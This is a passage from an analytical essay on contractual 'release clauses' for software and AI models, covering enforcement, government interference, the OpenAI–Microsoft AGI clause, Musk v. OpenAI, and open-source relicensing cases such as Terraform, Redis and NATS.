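A better clause lists the acts that users fear, such as refusing to supply a paying customer for any reason other than four stated ones, or charging anyone more than the published price. The list will miss some acts, and the owner will know which. The clause could instead rely on somebody else's finding, for example a competition authority's final decision that the owner abused its position. That gives the custodian a clear trigger, but the decision may take years.

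In expert determination, the parties agree to accept a named specialist's answer to a question instead of taking it to a judge. English courts rarely reopen that answer if the expert answered the question set in the contract. An engineer could decide within weeks whether a new version of Qt contained enough new functionality to count as an important release. But an engineer would be a poor choice to decide whether a company had acted in bad faith, because that requires witnesses, documents and cross-examination.

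Arbitration, a private trial before a judge whom the parties choose, suits that kind of dispute better. Arbitrators can usually order specific performance, and more than 170 countries have signed a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce foreign awards. Court judgments are harder to enforce abroad. The Qt agreement names an Oslo court, which is a sensible choice while the owner is Finnish, because European countries largely recognise each other's judgments. Its judgment would be harder to enforce against an owner with all its assets in California.

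Arbitration hearings are normally private, and a user who did not sign the arbitration agreement may be unable to take part. The contract should therefore require the arbitrators to publish their decision. It should also give them a deadline, since a six-month hearing removed the deterrent in the fast-moving example above.

### When the valuable thing is a secret file

A court can enforce a licence without giving users something they can use. In an order of 23 December 2025 in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc*, the judge granted a motion by Vizio on a narrow question. According to Baker Botts, the judge read version 2 of the GPL as requiring a company to share the code, but not to let customers reinstall a modified version on the device. The Software Freedom Conservancy maintains that owners are entitled to the installation scripts, and says it never argued that a modified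 television had to keep working. Whoever is right about the GPL, a release clause should explicitly mention installation scripts if users will need them.

AI models may raise a more basic difficulty. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright does not cover a model's weights because it excludes procedures. If they are right, a user who ignores the licence would not infringe copyright.

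The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but only people who dealt with the developer have agreed to its terms, and someone who gets the file from a third party has not. Even against a person who did agree, courts in some parts of the United States will not enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows. Henderson and Lemley think that terms against building competing models are even harder to enforce, because they also conflict with competition law and public policy. California's AI Transparency Act, which they discuss, requires a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled a labelling feature, but revocation has little effect if the licensee never needed permission.

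A court might still find that model weights contain enough authorship for copyright, since engineers make many choices about data and training that shape them. Henderson and Lemley themselves call the position on weights "far from clear". In practice, though, licences on published models have not restrained determined users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's open models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

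Weak copyright is less of a problem for a release clause, because the custodian is enforcing a known company's promise to hand over a file. Such a promise is the kind of "extra element" that kept copyright law from displacing the Conservancy's claim in 2023, so copyright law would probably not displace the custodian's claim either.

Weak copyright makes a present grant much less useful, because a custodian that has the file may not need a copyright licence. The custodian would still need the owner's consent to publish, since trade-secret law protects the file while it remains secret, so the contract should give that consent in advance. A copyleft release might also fail under weak copyright, because a company that improved the weights could ignore the duty to share its improvements.

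A release limited to a few named recipients would be fragile for the same reason. If one of them leaked the weights, the owner could sue that recipient but might have no claim against the thousands of people who downloaded the weights afterwards.

### When the government objects

Both English and American law generally excuse a party from a contractual duty that has become illegal to perform. A government can therefore stop a release by prohibiting it, without changing the contract.

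Export controls could block a release. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Under a similar rule, a custodian holding controlled weights would have to find out whether it could lawfully make them exempt by publishing them, and few volunteers would want to be the first to test that in court.

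Secrecy orders are narrower, because they apply to inventions in patent applications and would not normally cover code or weights that nobody had tried to patent. Under a 1951 statute, the US patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a government agency believes that publication would harm national security. An applicant who publishes anyway can go to prison for up to two years.

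A government can also use its power as a customer to put pressure on a technology's owner. The 2026 dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Defense Department is a recent example, though it concerned limits on use rather than a release. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government, citing national security, refused any restrictions.

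The department designated Anthropic a national security risk under a rarely used supply-chain law, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. It could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels instead. The label stops defence contractors from using the company's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported, so it threatened sales well beyond the contract in dispute. Anthropic (2026) noted in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that there were two designations, under different statutes. It challenged them in separate courts, with different results.

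In late March, a San Francisco judge suspended one Pentagon designation of Anthropic as "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious". Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* noted that the department could still hire other contractors. On 27 August, the same court ruled that designation unlawful and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Judge Rita Lin observed that the department had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage.

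In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital technology during a war. At a hearing in May, the judges doubted that they could second-guess the Defense Secretary, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that disliked the product could choose not to buy it.

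The pressure on Anthropic continued after the August ruling. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes a senior official, Emil Michael, as saying the company was still designated. He may have meant the designation the Washington court had left in place.

An owner bound by a release clause could face the same choice between its contract and its largest customers, and so could a custodian that depended on public funds. A court might eventually rule in their favour, but Anthropic waited almost six months for a final ruling in one of its two cases, and many companies would give in sooner. There is also a case for letting the government win, since few people would want a private contract written years earlier to decide whether hostile states gain a dangerous capability.

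The contract can at least limit the damage from a legal ban by stipulating that the ban only suspends the release, that the custodian must release whatever the ban does not cover, and that an owner which lobbied for the ban has broken its promise. Keeping a copy of the technology in a second country would make a national ban less effective, but sending it there may require an export licence.

### Promises on the scale of the Windfall Clause

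The Windfall Clause is a 2020 proposal under which AI companies would promise to give away a large share of any profits so extreme that only an economic transformation through AI could produce them. The companies would share money but keep their technology, so it is not a release clause. But it led to an argument about whether the law can hold a company to a promise of enormous value made long before anyone knows whether it will matter.

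The first dispute was over whether directors could sign the promise, since shareholders might sue them for giving away the company's money. Supporters answered that American courts usually defer to business decisions made in good faith. They added that the directors would be signing when a windfall was unlikely and the benefits to the company's reputation were immediate, so the expected cost would be low. Critics replied that a company may sign for that reason and then, once the profits arrive, have every reason to look for a way out.

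The Windfall Clause is in some ways easier to enforce than a release. It requires a payment, which courts routinely order, and its trigger is a level of profit rather than a breach, so the rule against penalties should not apply. But the promise resembles a gift. English law enforces a promise of a gift only if the donor makes it in a formal deed, and American courts are inconsistent about enforcing charitable pledges. A careful drafter would use a deed or have the company receive something in return. Since "humanity" cannot sue, the drafter would also name a trustee with the right to do so.

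A company might also keep to the wording of a windfall promise and pay almost nothing. Supporters of the promise suggested that the company could give new investors shares with a better claim on the windfall. A critic with experience as an equity analyst calculated the effect if the promise covered only the shares that existed at signing. If the top rate is 50% and there are 80 such shares, issuing ten more cuts the effective rate to 50% × 80/90, or about 44%. If later funding rounds reduce the original shares to 1% of the total, the rate falls to 0.5%. The owner of a technology could similarly avoid a release clause by putting its new work into a subsidiary that never signed it.

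Large stakes alone do not stop judges from enforcing a contract. In 2001 a Delaware court ordered the meat company Tyson to complete a multibillion-dollar takeover that it regretted. But Tyson had to obey the court, and a company that earned several per cent of the world's income might not have to. It could litigate for decades, move its assets, or persuade a legislature to cancel the promise. The government could also tax the windfall first, which no private contract can prevent.

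Supporters of the Windfall Clause cannot fully answer the objection that a company may become too powerful to sue, because nobody can set aside profits that do not yet exist. A custodian that insists on regular deposits is better placed, since it can get a working copy of the technology before the owner becomes that powerful.

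## How the parties can bargain a clause away

The parties to a licence can agree to drop a release clause, even one that a court would enforce. The parties to a contract may generally change any part of it by agreement, including a part that forbids changes. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, wrote in Beatty v. Guggenheim (1919): "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other."

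People who rely on a clause but didn't sign the contract therefore depend on those who did. Suppose a clause is worth 100 to the public, costs an investor 60, and is worth 20 to the technology's owner, mainly as something to bargain with. Without breaking the contract, the investor can pay the owner 40 to delete the clause, which leaves each of them 20 better off and the public 100 worse off.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, made a trade of roughly this kind in 2025 and 2026.

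### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a clause that limited Microsoft's rights once artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It presented the clause as a safeguard against commercial control of that technology, but this was not a release clause, because it would not have opened anything to the public.

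When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its computing costs (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract stayed confidential until 2026, when it became an exhibit in a lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract was 36 pages long and used almost the same definition of AGI as OpenAI's public charter.

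OpenAI's board decided whether a system met that definition. In a description of its structure quoted by Fortune (2024), the company wrote that AGI was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The board was therefore a kind of custodian of this exclusion, but it also ran one of the two companies that could amend the contract.

The trigger had apparently changed by then. Willison cites a December 2024 report by The Information that, under an undisclosed agreement from the previous year, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. If the report is right, the parties had replaced a test of what AI could do with a test of whether it could earn enough to pay Microsoft and the other early investors in full, and the public found out about a year later.

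On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement that changed the clause. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusivity and the revenue share that OpenAI paid it. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which did not include model weights, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

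So Microsoft would keep the models themselves after AGI, and most of the original safeguard had gone.

On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people about their partnership. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). That was presumably true at the time, but the statement did not commit them to anything.

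Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and Field (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*.

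| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | No longer relevant to the announced terms |
| Microsoft's access to models made after AGI | None | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence | Does not cover AGI | Ends at AGI | Already ended |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Do not cover AGI | End when the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a cap |

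*Our structure*, the web page that describes OpenAI's governance, no longer includes the exclusion of AGI either. Neither company has much reason to restore it. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to 30 September, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

### What each side got

By October 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. It needed Microsoft's consent to do so. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI could lose up to $10 billion of investment if it did not convert by the end of the year.

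Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, feared a premature declaration of AGI. OpenAI could gain leverage by threatening to declare AGI, much as a custodian could by threatening a wrongful release.

Microsoft consented to the conversion and received a stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion, along with rights to post-AGI models and permission to pursue AGI without OpenAI. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. This permission matters for any release clause because an owner that has already sold exclusive rights may need the buyer's consent before it can open the technology.

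In April, OpenAI won the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider. It had already agreed in February to sell one of them through Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute that deal, according to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). The cap on payments was also valuable to OpenAI. In *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), PitchBook puts the cap at $38 billion, expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028, and calculates that without it OpenAI could not break even before its infrastructure bills peak.

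Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share and no longer risked losing its own share if a technical breakthrough occurred. One analyst Foley quotes thought the looser terms would also help with regulators worried about lock-in.

These are ordinary commercial reasons, and each company could defend the deal to its shareholders, but the public took no part in the negotiations. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned over the restructuring, argues in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the biggest loss was the public's exclusive claim on AGI. In Whitmer's reading, under the 2019 structure a non-profit would have governed AGI for everyone's benefit and Microsoft's licence would have ended.

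"Claim" may be too strong, since the public could not have enforced it and OpenAI could have sold AGI to other customers. The April amendment also reduced Microsoft's control in one respect, by ending its exclusivity. But under the old terms, a board with a charitable mission could at least have decided what to do with AGI without having to share it with Microsoft.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners including Whitmer, noted in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. He may not use the term as the contract does, but the companies agreed to the clause when AGI seemed remote and dropped it within months of the date he expected. The party that a clause restricts stands to lose more from it as the trigger approaches, so that party will offer the most to remove it just before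 the public would need it.

### The promise to help a rival

Nobody has had to bargain away another promise, which OpenAI made in its 2018 charter. If a rival that shares its values and takes safety seriously is about to reach AGI first, OpenAI will give up the race and help that rival instead. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

If OpenAI kept this promise, it might hand over more than most release clauses require, including its engineers' help. But the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and names no beneficiary who could enforce it. A rival that thought it qualified would have no contract with OpenAI and would have paid nothing for the promise. OpenAI would decide whether the rival was safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, and it would have an obvious interest in finding that the rival did not qualify.

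OpenAI tried to stop its investors from obstructing the promise. When it created its for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) wrote that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the charter ahead of their financial stake, and that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got nothing. Those agreements made it harder for an investor to complain if OpenAI helped a rival, but they gave the rival no right to demand help.

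In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was committed "legally and personally" to its mission, but reserved the right to update how it carried it out. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and any excess was to go to the non-profit. The 2025 restructuring abolished the cap and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ordinary shares and a warrant for more.

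The promise to assist a rival is still in the charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and companies there, required the new corporation to adopt the charter when they allowed the restructuring. That might give them grounds to object if OpenAI ignored the promise. Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how OpenAI regards the promise today, and asked the company to explain how it would carry it out.

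### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024 to hold the company to its founding promises. He argued that Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, had used a charity to enrich themselves.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring immediately. But she thought there was a serious question whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use money for a stated public purpose. According to Fortune (2025), she strongly indicated she would be inclined to stop the restructuring if they had. In January 2026, she sent the case to a jury.

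By then little of the original complaint was left. In a court filing that April, OpenAI (2026) counted 26 claims, four of which were set for trial. The jury considered two, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, argued that no evidence showed that Musk's donations came with restrictions or that OpenAI's leaders had committed to keep running the business as a non-profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Musk had taken part in discussions about a for-profit arm before he left the board.

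On 18 May, after less than two hours, the jury found that both claims were too late, so it never decided who was right. The judge accepted its advisory verdict. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the time limit was three years and that the jurors found Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. Musk said he would appeal. Al Jazeera's *Elon Musk loses US lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes the judge as saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, which would make an appeal difficult.

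The case therefore leaves open whether a company's founding promises can bind it, but it shows how hard they are to enforce when the owner departs from them gradually. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 and completed the restructuring in October 2025, more than a year after Musk sued. Someone who waits to see whether a small change will turn into a large one may run out of time to object to either. A release clause with recurring duties, such as publishing a version every year, is safer because each missed duty can count as a separate breach.

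Musk was also an awkward representative of the public because he owned a competing AI company. OpenAI argued that he had tried to hire away its staff to build a rival, and that this should count against him in court. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury did not reach that argument or the question of whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a trust.

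### When an amendment is justified

OpenAI and Microsoft could reply that the AGI clause had become unworkable. In 2019 AGI may have looked like a single, recognisable event. The Decoder reports that by 2025 Altman was calling AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed claims of an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had written that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

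This is a good argument against the old trigger. A judge would struggle to decide whether a system outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, and tens of billions of dollars could depend on the answer. Leaving the decision to OpenAI was also unreasonable, because OpenAI had a financial interest in the outcome. The expert panel fixed that problem, and the clause would have been stronger if the companies had stopped there.

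The companies also agreed that Microsoft would keep its access to the models after AGI, and the vagueness of the term "AGI" does not explain that change. If they had only wanted a clearer trigger, they could have chosen a measurable one, such as a set level of revenue, or a fixed date on which Microsoft's rights would end. The present licence does have a date, 2032, but Altman expected AGI years before then.

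Drafters should therefore expect to update a release clause, and can write the contract so that updating the trigger does not become an excuse to weaken the remedy. KDE's foundation, for instance, will have to replace a reference to an outdated Linux display system. The contract could allow a new trigger only if an independent expert certifies that it would release the technology at least as early as the old one in every scenario on an agreed list. The old trigger would stay in force until the expert certifies the new one.

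### Making a clause harder to remove

The most direct protection is to require any amendment to have the consent of a custodian independent of both companies. KDE had this role in the Qt agreement, so in 2020 its representatives could refuse the changes that Qt's owner wanted.

OpenAI's non-profit formally controlled the company but had little independence from it. In September 2026 all but one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board. Its shares in the company, then worth nearly $200 billion, also gave it a reason to favour the company's commercial success. In the invented example above, a custodian in this position might accept 40 for a clause worth 100 to the public. A custodian should hold no shares in the owner, and its statutes should forbid it to take payment for agreeing to an amendment.

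Custodians inside a company do sometimes act. Zico Kolter, the one director who sat only on the non-profit's board, chairs its safety committee. He testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had met no resistance. But delaying a product for safety checks hurts the company much less than refusing a deal its restructuring depends on.

A public official can act as a further check. Under the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, the non-profit must approve certain changes in writing, including any change to the company's mission. It must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, or a reduction in its own special voting rights. As Not For Private Gain describes them, neither list includes amendments to a commercial licence, so the April deal with Microsoft apparently needed no notice.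 To guarantee notice of changes to a release clause, the agreements would have to list the clause by name. Even then, three weeks is very little time for an official to study a complicated contract and go to court.

Rights that somebody already holds are harder to bargain away than promises about the future. If OpenAI had in 2019 granted an independent trust a licence to its post-AGI models, to take effect when AGI arrived, OpenAI and Microsoft could not have cancelled it without the trust's agreement. The parties might still stop the licence from covering new versions, so the grant should cover future versions from the start.

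Under England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, the parties to a contract usually cannot remove the rights of an outsider named as a beneficiary without the outsider's consent once the outsider has accepted the promise or foreseeably relied on it. American courts generally follow a similar rule. But the English Act lets the parties reserve the power to amend without that consent, and a careful owner will ask for this. Users would be wise to check for such a reservation before they build on the technology.

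It would also help if any change that weakened the clause took effect only two years after the change was published. The owner and an investor could then not remove the clause in time to avoid a trigger that was a few months away. Shortening the delay would have to require the custodian's consent, or the parties could amend the delay as well.

None of this works well in secret. For years outsiders knew the AGI clause only from brief announcements and leaks, and *Vow Renewal in Silicon Valley?*, a commentary on the February statement, complained of having to rely on "self-serving" press releases. The Qt agreement is public, so a developer can compare each version with the last. If the contract requires the owner to publish a proposed amendment before signing it, users have time to object, or to move to another technology before they become more dependent on this one. Publication alone may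 not be enough to stop an amendment, since OpenAI announced the October changes openly and they went ahead.

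## How release clauses compare with open-source licensing

OpenAI and Microsoft could drop the AGI clause because the public held no rights under it. An owner cannot withdraw an open-source licence as easily, because everyone who has received a copy of the program already has a licence and can go on using, changing and sharing that version.

A recent example is OpenRadioss, a program that engineers use to simulate how structures deform under extreme loads. Altair made the code open source in 2022, and Siemens acquired it by buying Altair in 2025. In autumn 2026, according to OpenNET's *Проект Rocky Linux анонсировал OpenCourant, форк OpenRadioss* (2026), Siemens deleted the code from the sharing site GitHub, shut down the project's website and directed users to a paid product. Within days, the non-profit foundation behind the Rocky Linux operating system announced a fork called OpenCourant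 under the same copyleft licence. Users had kept their rights, but the program still needed repair, and Hall (2026) reported in *Rocky Linux Rescues OpenRadioss From Siemens' Dumpster* that contributors were helping to restore missing components.

A fork of an open-source project keeps the code but may lose the project's name, its web domain and the channel through which users get updates. *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?* (Robertson, 2026) compares seven forks by who ended up with each of these. If a fork loses all three, its developers have to persuade each user to switch.

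An open licence covers only the versions the owner publishes under it. A company that controls all the rights can publish its next version on closed terms, and the open version then goes out of date unless somebody else maintains it. A release clause can cover later versions, as the Qt agreement does for code the company has published, but it gives users nothing until it is triggered.

### Terraform and Redis

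HashiCorp used this freedom in August 2023, when it moved Terraform to the Business Source License. In its announcement, it complained of vendors that profited from open-source code "without providing material contributions back". The new licence applied to "all future releases", so competitors could not use HashiCorp's later bug fixes or security patches. The old version was still open, but few businesses want to run their infrastructure on a tool that no longer gets security patches.

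Some of those competitors asked HashiCorp to reverse the decision. When it did not, OpenTofu announced a fork of Terraform fifteen days after the licence change. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, accepted the fork as one of its projects.

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory for speed. Foster (2024) points out in *The New Dynamics of Open Source* that its owner, also called Redis, wrote in 2018 that the program would always remain under the permissive BSD licence. In March 2024 the company moved it to licences that restrict selling Redis as an online service. The company had made its promise only in a blog post, with no custodian to enforce it and no penalty for breaking it. Eight days after the change, former contributors launched a fork called Valkey at the Linux Foundation.

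Both forks started far sooner than a release under the Qt agreement could, because such a release takes at least fifteen months. Nobody had to prove that a trigger had occurred or wait for a cure period to end.

Redis returned to an open licence in May 2025 by offering version 8 under the AGPL, a copyleft licence that also obliges companies running a modified version as an online service to share their changes. Its chief executive, Trollope (2025), wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the 2024 licence change had "achieved our goal", because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with its community. According to LWN's *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license (Redis blog)*, Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, had rejoined the company and wanted his new code to be open. The fork probably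 contributed to the return, but it is hard to say how much.

Redis users did not get the old terms back, since the AGPL is much stricter than BSD. Techzine's *Valkey the open source Redis fork built for true community governance* notes that Redis can copy Valkey's BSD code into its own program, while Valkey cannot copy Redis's AGPL code. Similarly, after a release under a permissive licence, the former owner could take every improvement the public made and keep its own improvements closed.

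### What the forks needed

Foster counted the people who made at least five commits (recorded changes to the code) to each project in the year before and the year after each licence change or fork. The counts for Redis after the change and for Valkey cover six months.

| Project | Before the change | After the change | The fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform | 21 employees, 2 outsiders | 24 employees, 2 outsiders | 31 people at 11 organisations, none of whom had worked on Terraform |
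| Redis | 6 employees, 12 outsiders | 7 employees, no outsiders | 29 people at 10 organisations, 18 of whom had worked on Redis |

When Redis dropped its open-source licence, it lost all its regular outside contributors, who had made 54% of the commits in the previous year. HashiCorp lost almost no contributors when it did the same with Terraform, because its own staff had written nearly all of the code.

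Valkey has remained active since then. In *Community Erosion Post License Change*, Visser (2025) counted 865 proposed code changes to Valkey in 2025, up to November, and 537 to Redis. Visser's employer, Percona, sells support for Valkey. RedMonk, an analyst firm whose clients include Amazon and Google, found a smaller lead in *Two Years of Valkey* (2026). It reported that Valkey had slightly more commits than Redis in most months and showed no sign of the decline that usually follows a fork.

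The evidence on adoption is weaker. AWS's *Valkey turns two* reports 100 million downloads of one packaged form of Valkey and says tens of thousands of customers of Amazon's own database service have moved to it. Cloud Native Now's *OpenTofu Project Adds OCI Registry to Share and Reuse Components* puts OpenTofu's downloads at about 20 million. Automated systems download the same program repeatedly, so neither total is a good guide to the number of users. OpenTofu is still under active development, though, as Linuxiac's *OpenTofu 1.13 IaC Tool Brings Windows ARM64 Support, Smarter Planning* (2026) reported a substantial new version in September.

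Both forks had support from companies that would have lost business without them. Amazon and Google were selling Redis as a service. Spacelift, env0 and Scalr sold products built around Terraform. OpenTofu listed pledges from these three and a fourth company, Harness, to pay for 18 full-time engineers for at least five years.

env0, one of these sponsors, wrote in *Announcing OpenTF fork of Terraform* that HashiCorp had effectively maintained Terraform with about five full-time staff. Foster's count of 21 regular contributors suggests a bigger job, though some of them may have worked on it only part-time. Although Harness had promised as many engineers as Spacelift, its staff made 17 commits to OpenTofu's main repository in the first year, compared with 328 by Spacelift's staff. Harness may have paid for work elsewhere, but OpenTofu's users had no contract that would let them check.

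Few projects have a sponsor like Amazon, which forked Elastic's search engine after Elastic moved it to closed terms. Foster found about 18 projects that companies had moved to closed terms since 2018, but only five lasting forks, all after decisions by HashiCorp, Redis or Elastic. KDE's volunteers in 1998 were more like users of the remaining projects, which had no lasting fork.

The possibility of a fork does not seem to deter owners much either. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) catalogues 105 data and AI tools whose owners restricted or abandoned their open versions. The rate rose from about 2.7 a year in 2018–2020 to 4.2 a year since 2024, although all these owners knew that users could fork. Foster cites a RedMonk analysis that found no evidence that such licence changes affected the companies' finances. So the owners may have gained nothing, but the forks did them no visible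 financial harm. These figures leave out any owners who stayed open because they feared a fork.

A release clause could have threatened HashiCorp with a larger loss than its open-source licence did. OpenTofu's developers started from the last open version of Terraform and had to write their own improvements, whereas a custodian could also have released HashiCorp's later versions. The custodian would not have needed an escrow deposit, because HashiCorp still publishes its source code and restricts only what people may do with it.

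### Who is able to change the licence

HashiCorp could change Terraform's licence because it had asked outside programmers to sign a contributor agreement. They kept the copyright in their work but licensed the company to publish it on any terms. Everyone else had to follow Terraform's open licence, which requires anyone who distributes modified files to share the source code for those files.

The agreement's introduction said it would ensure that HashiCorp's projects "remain licensed under Free and Open Source licenses". *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF* (Edge, 2023) found that the company later replaced those words with "source code-available licenses" but left the legal terms unchanged. The reassurance was therefore outside the terms that gave HashiCorp its power. OpenTofu wrote that most of its supporters would never have signed if Terraform had been under the new licence at the time.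 A contributor who wants protection should ask for a limit in the grant itself, such as the newer fiduciary agreement's rule that the trustee may use only approved open licences.

Linux has no such agreement. Tens of thousands of people and companies own parts of it, and Edge considers changing the licence "effectively impossible".

Scattered ownership also obstructs changes that most people want. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, has spent eight years moving to a new open licence. Hall (2026), in *Eight Years Later, LLVM Puts Relicensing to Bed*, reports that new contributions have used the new licence since 2019, but moving the older code has taken much longer and is not quite finished.

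Scattering copyright among many contributors prevents a project from being closed only if the licence is copyleft. Redis did not need a contributor agreement to close its later versions, because outsiders had contributed under the BSD licence, which allows this. Dmitrenko credits scattered copyright with protecting the PostgreSQL database, but PostgreSQL also has a permissive licence. It is safe mainly because no single company controls the project or its official releases.

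Control of a project's name can matter as much as copyright. In April 2025, Synadia, the company behind the messaging system NATS, tried to withdraw NATS from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, and move it to the Business Source License. According to Dmitrenko, the Linux Foundation held the trademark, and Synadia settled within weeks. The core of NATS stayed open, and Synadia may sell a separate closed product.

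Dmitrenko found that owners had restricted or abandoned 23 of the 61 projects under a single company's control (38%), but only 2 of the 43 that belonged to foundations (5%). Among the single-company projects, the rate was almost the same for permissive and copyleft licences. The sample is not random, and a company that expects to close its software later is unlikely to give it to a foundation. But the difference is large, and the NATS case shows how a foundation can cause it.

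A company can restrict a project even when the project belongs to a foundation. Linkerd, a tool for managing traffic between programs, belongs to the same foundation as NATS, but one company, Buoyant, employs all its core maintainers. In February 2024 Buoyant left the source code open but stopped publishing free stable releases, and it now provides stable releases only through its commercial product. Of the 29 restrictions in Dmitrenko's catalogue, 13 involved no change of licence. The trigger for a release clause should therefore cover the withdrawal of features and usable releases as well as a change of licence.

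### Opening on a fixed date

The Business Source License is a compromise between closed and open terms. MariaDB, a database company, wrote it for its product MaxScale. Anyone may read and modify the source code, but using it in a live business system requires a paid licence unless the owner grants an exception. Each version of MaxScale becomes open under the GPL four years after its release. Schoen and colleagues list sixteen well-known projects that use the licence, whose code becomes open after two to five years.

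HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023) automatically converts each version of the software to an open licence. The company "hereby grants" everyone that licence, effective no later than the fourth anniversary of the version's publication. Because the grant has already been made, users don't need a custodian or a court to decide whether the owner has misbehaved.

A licence that releases each version on a fixed date does not punish misconduct. An owner that triples its prices loses its exclusive rights to a version on the same day as an owner that treats its customers well. The date limits how long an owner can exploit users of that version, but gives the owner no reason to behave better in the meantime.

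Technology can also lose much of its value during the four-year wait. A version that HashiCorp publishes on 1 March 2027 will become open on 1 March 2031. If its value halves every four years, the public gets half of the original value. If it halves every six months, as in the earlier fast-moving example, the public gets about 0.4%.

The Business Source License does not bind the owner's future versions. The database CockroachDB adopted it in 2019 and moved to fully proprietary terms in 2024. Versions already published under the licence still become open source on their scheduled dates, but later versions have no such date.

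Some owners would lose little by opening sooner. The makers of Ghostscript, a program for processing printable documents, used to publish each version under the GPL after a delay of about a year. According to Schoen and colleagues, they dropped the delay after concluding that it had little effect on sales, because customers were paying to avoid the GPL's conditions. The same may not be true for most owners who use the Business Source License, since fourteen of the sixteen projects convert to a permissive licence, which lacks those conditions.

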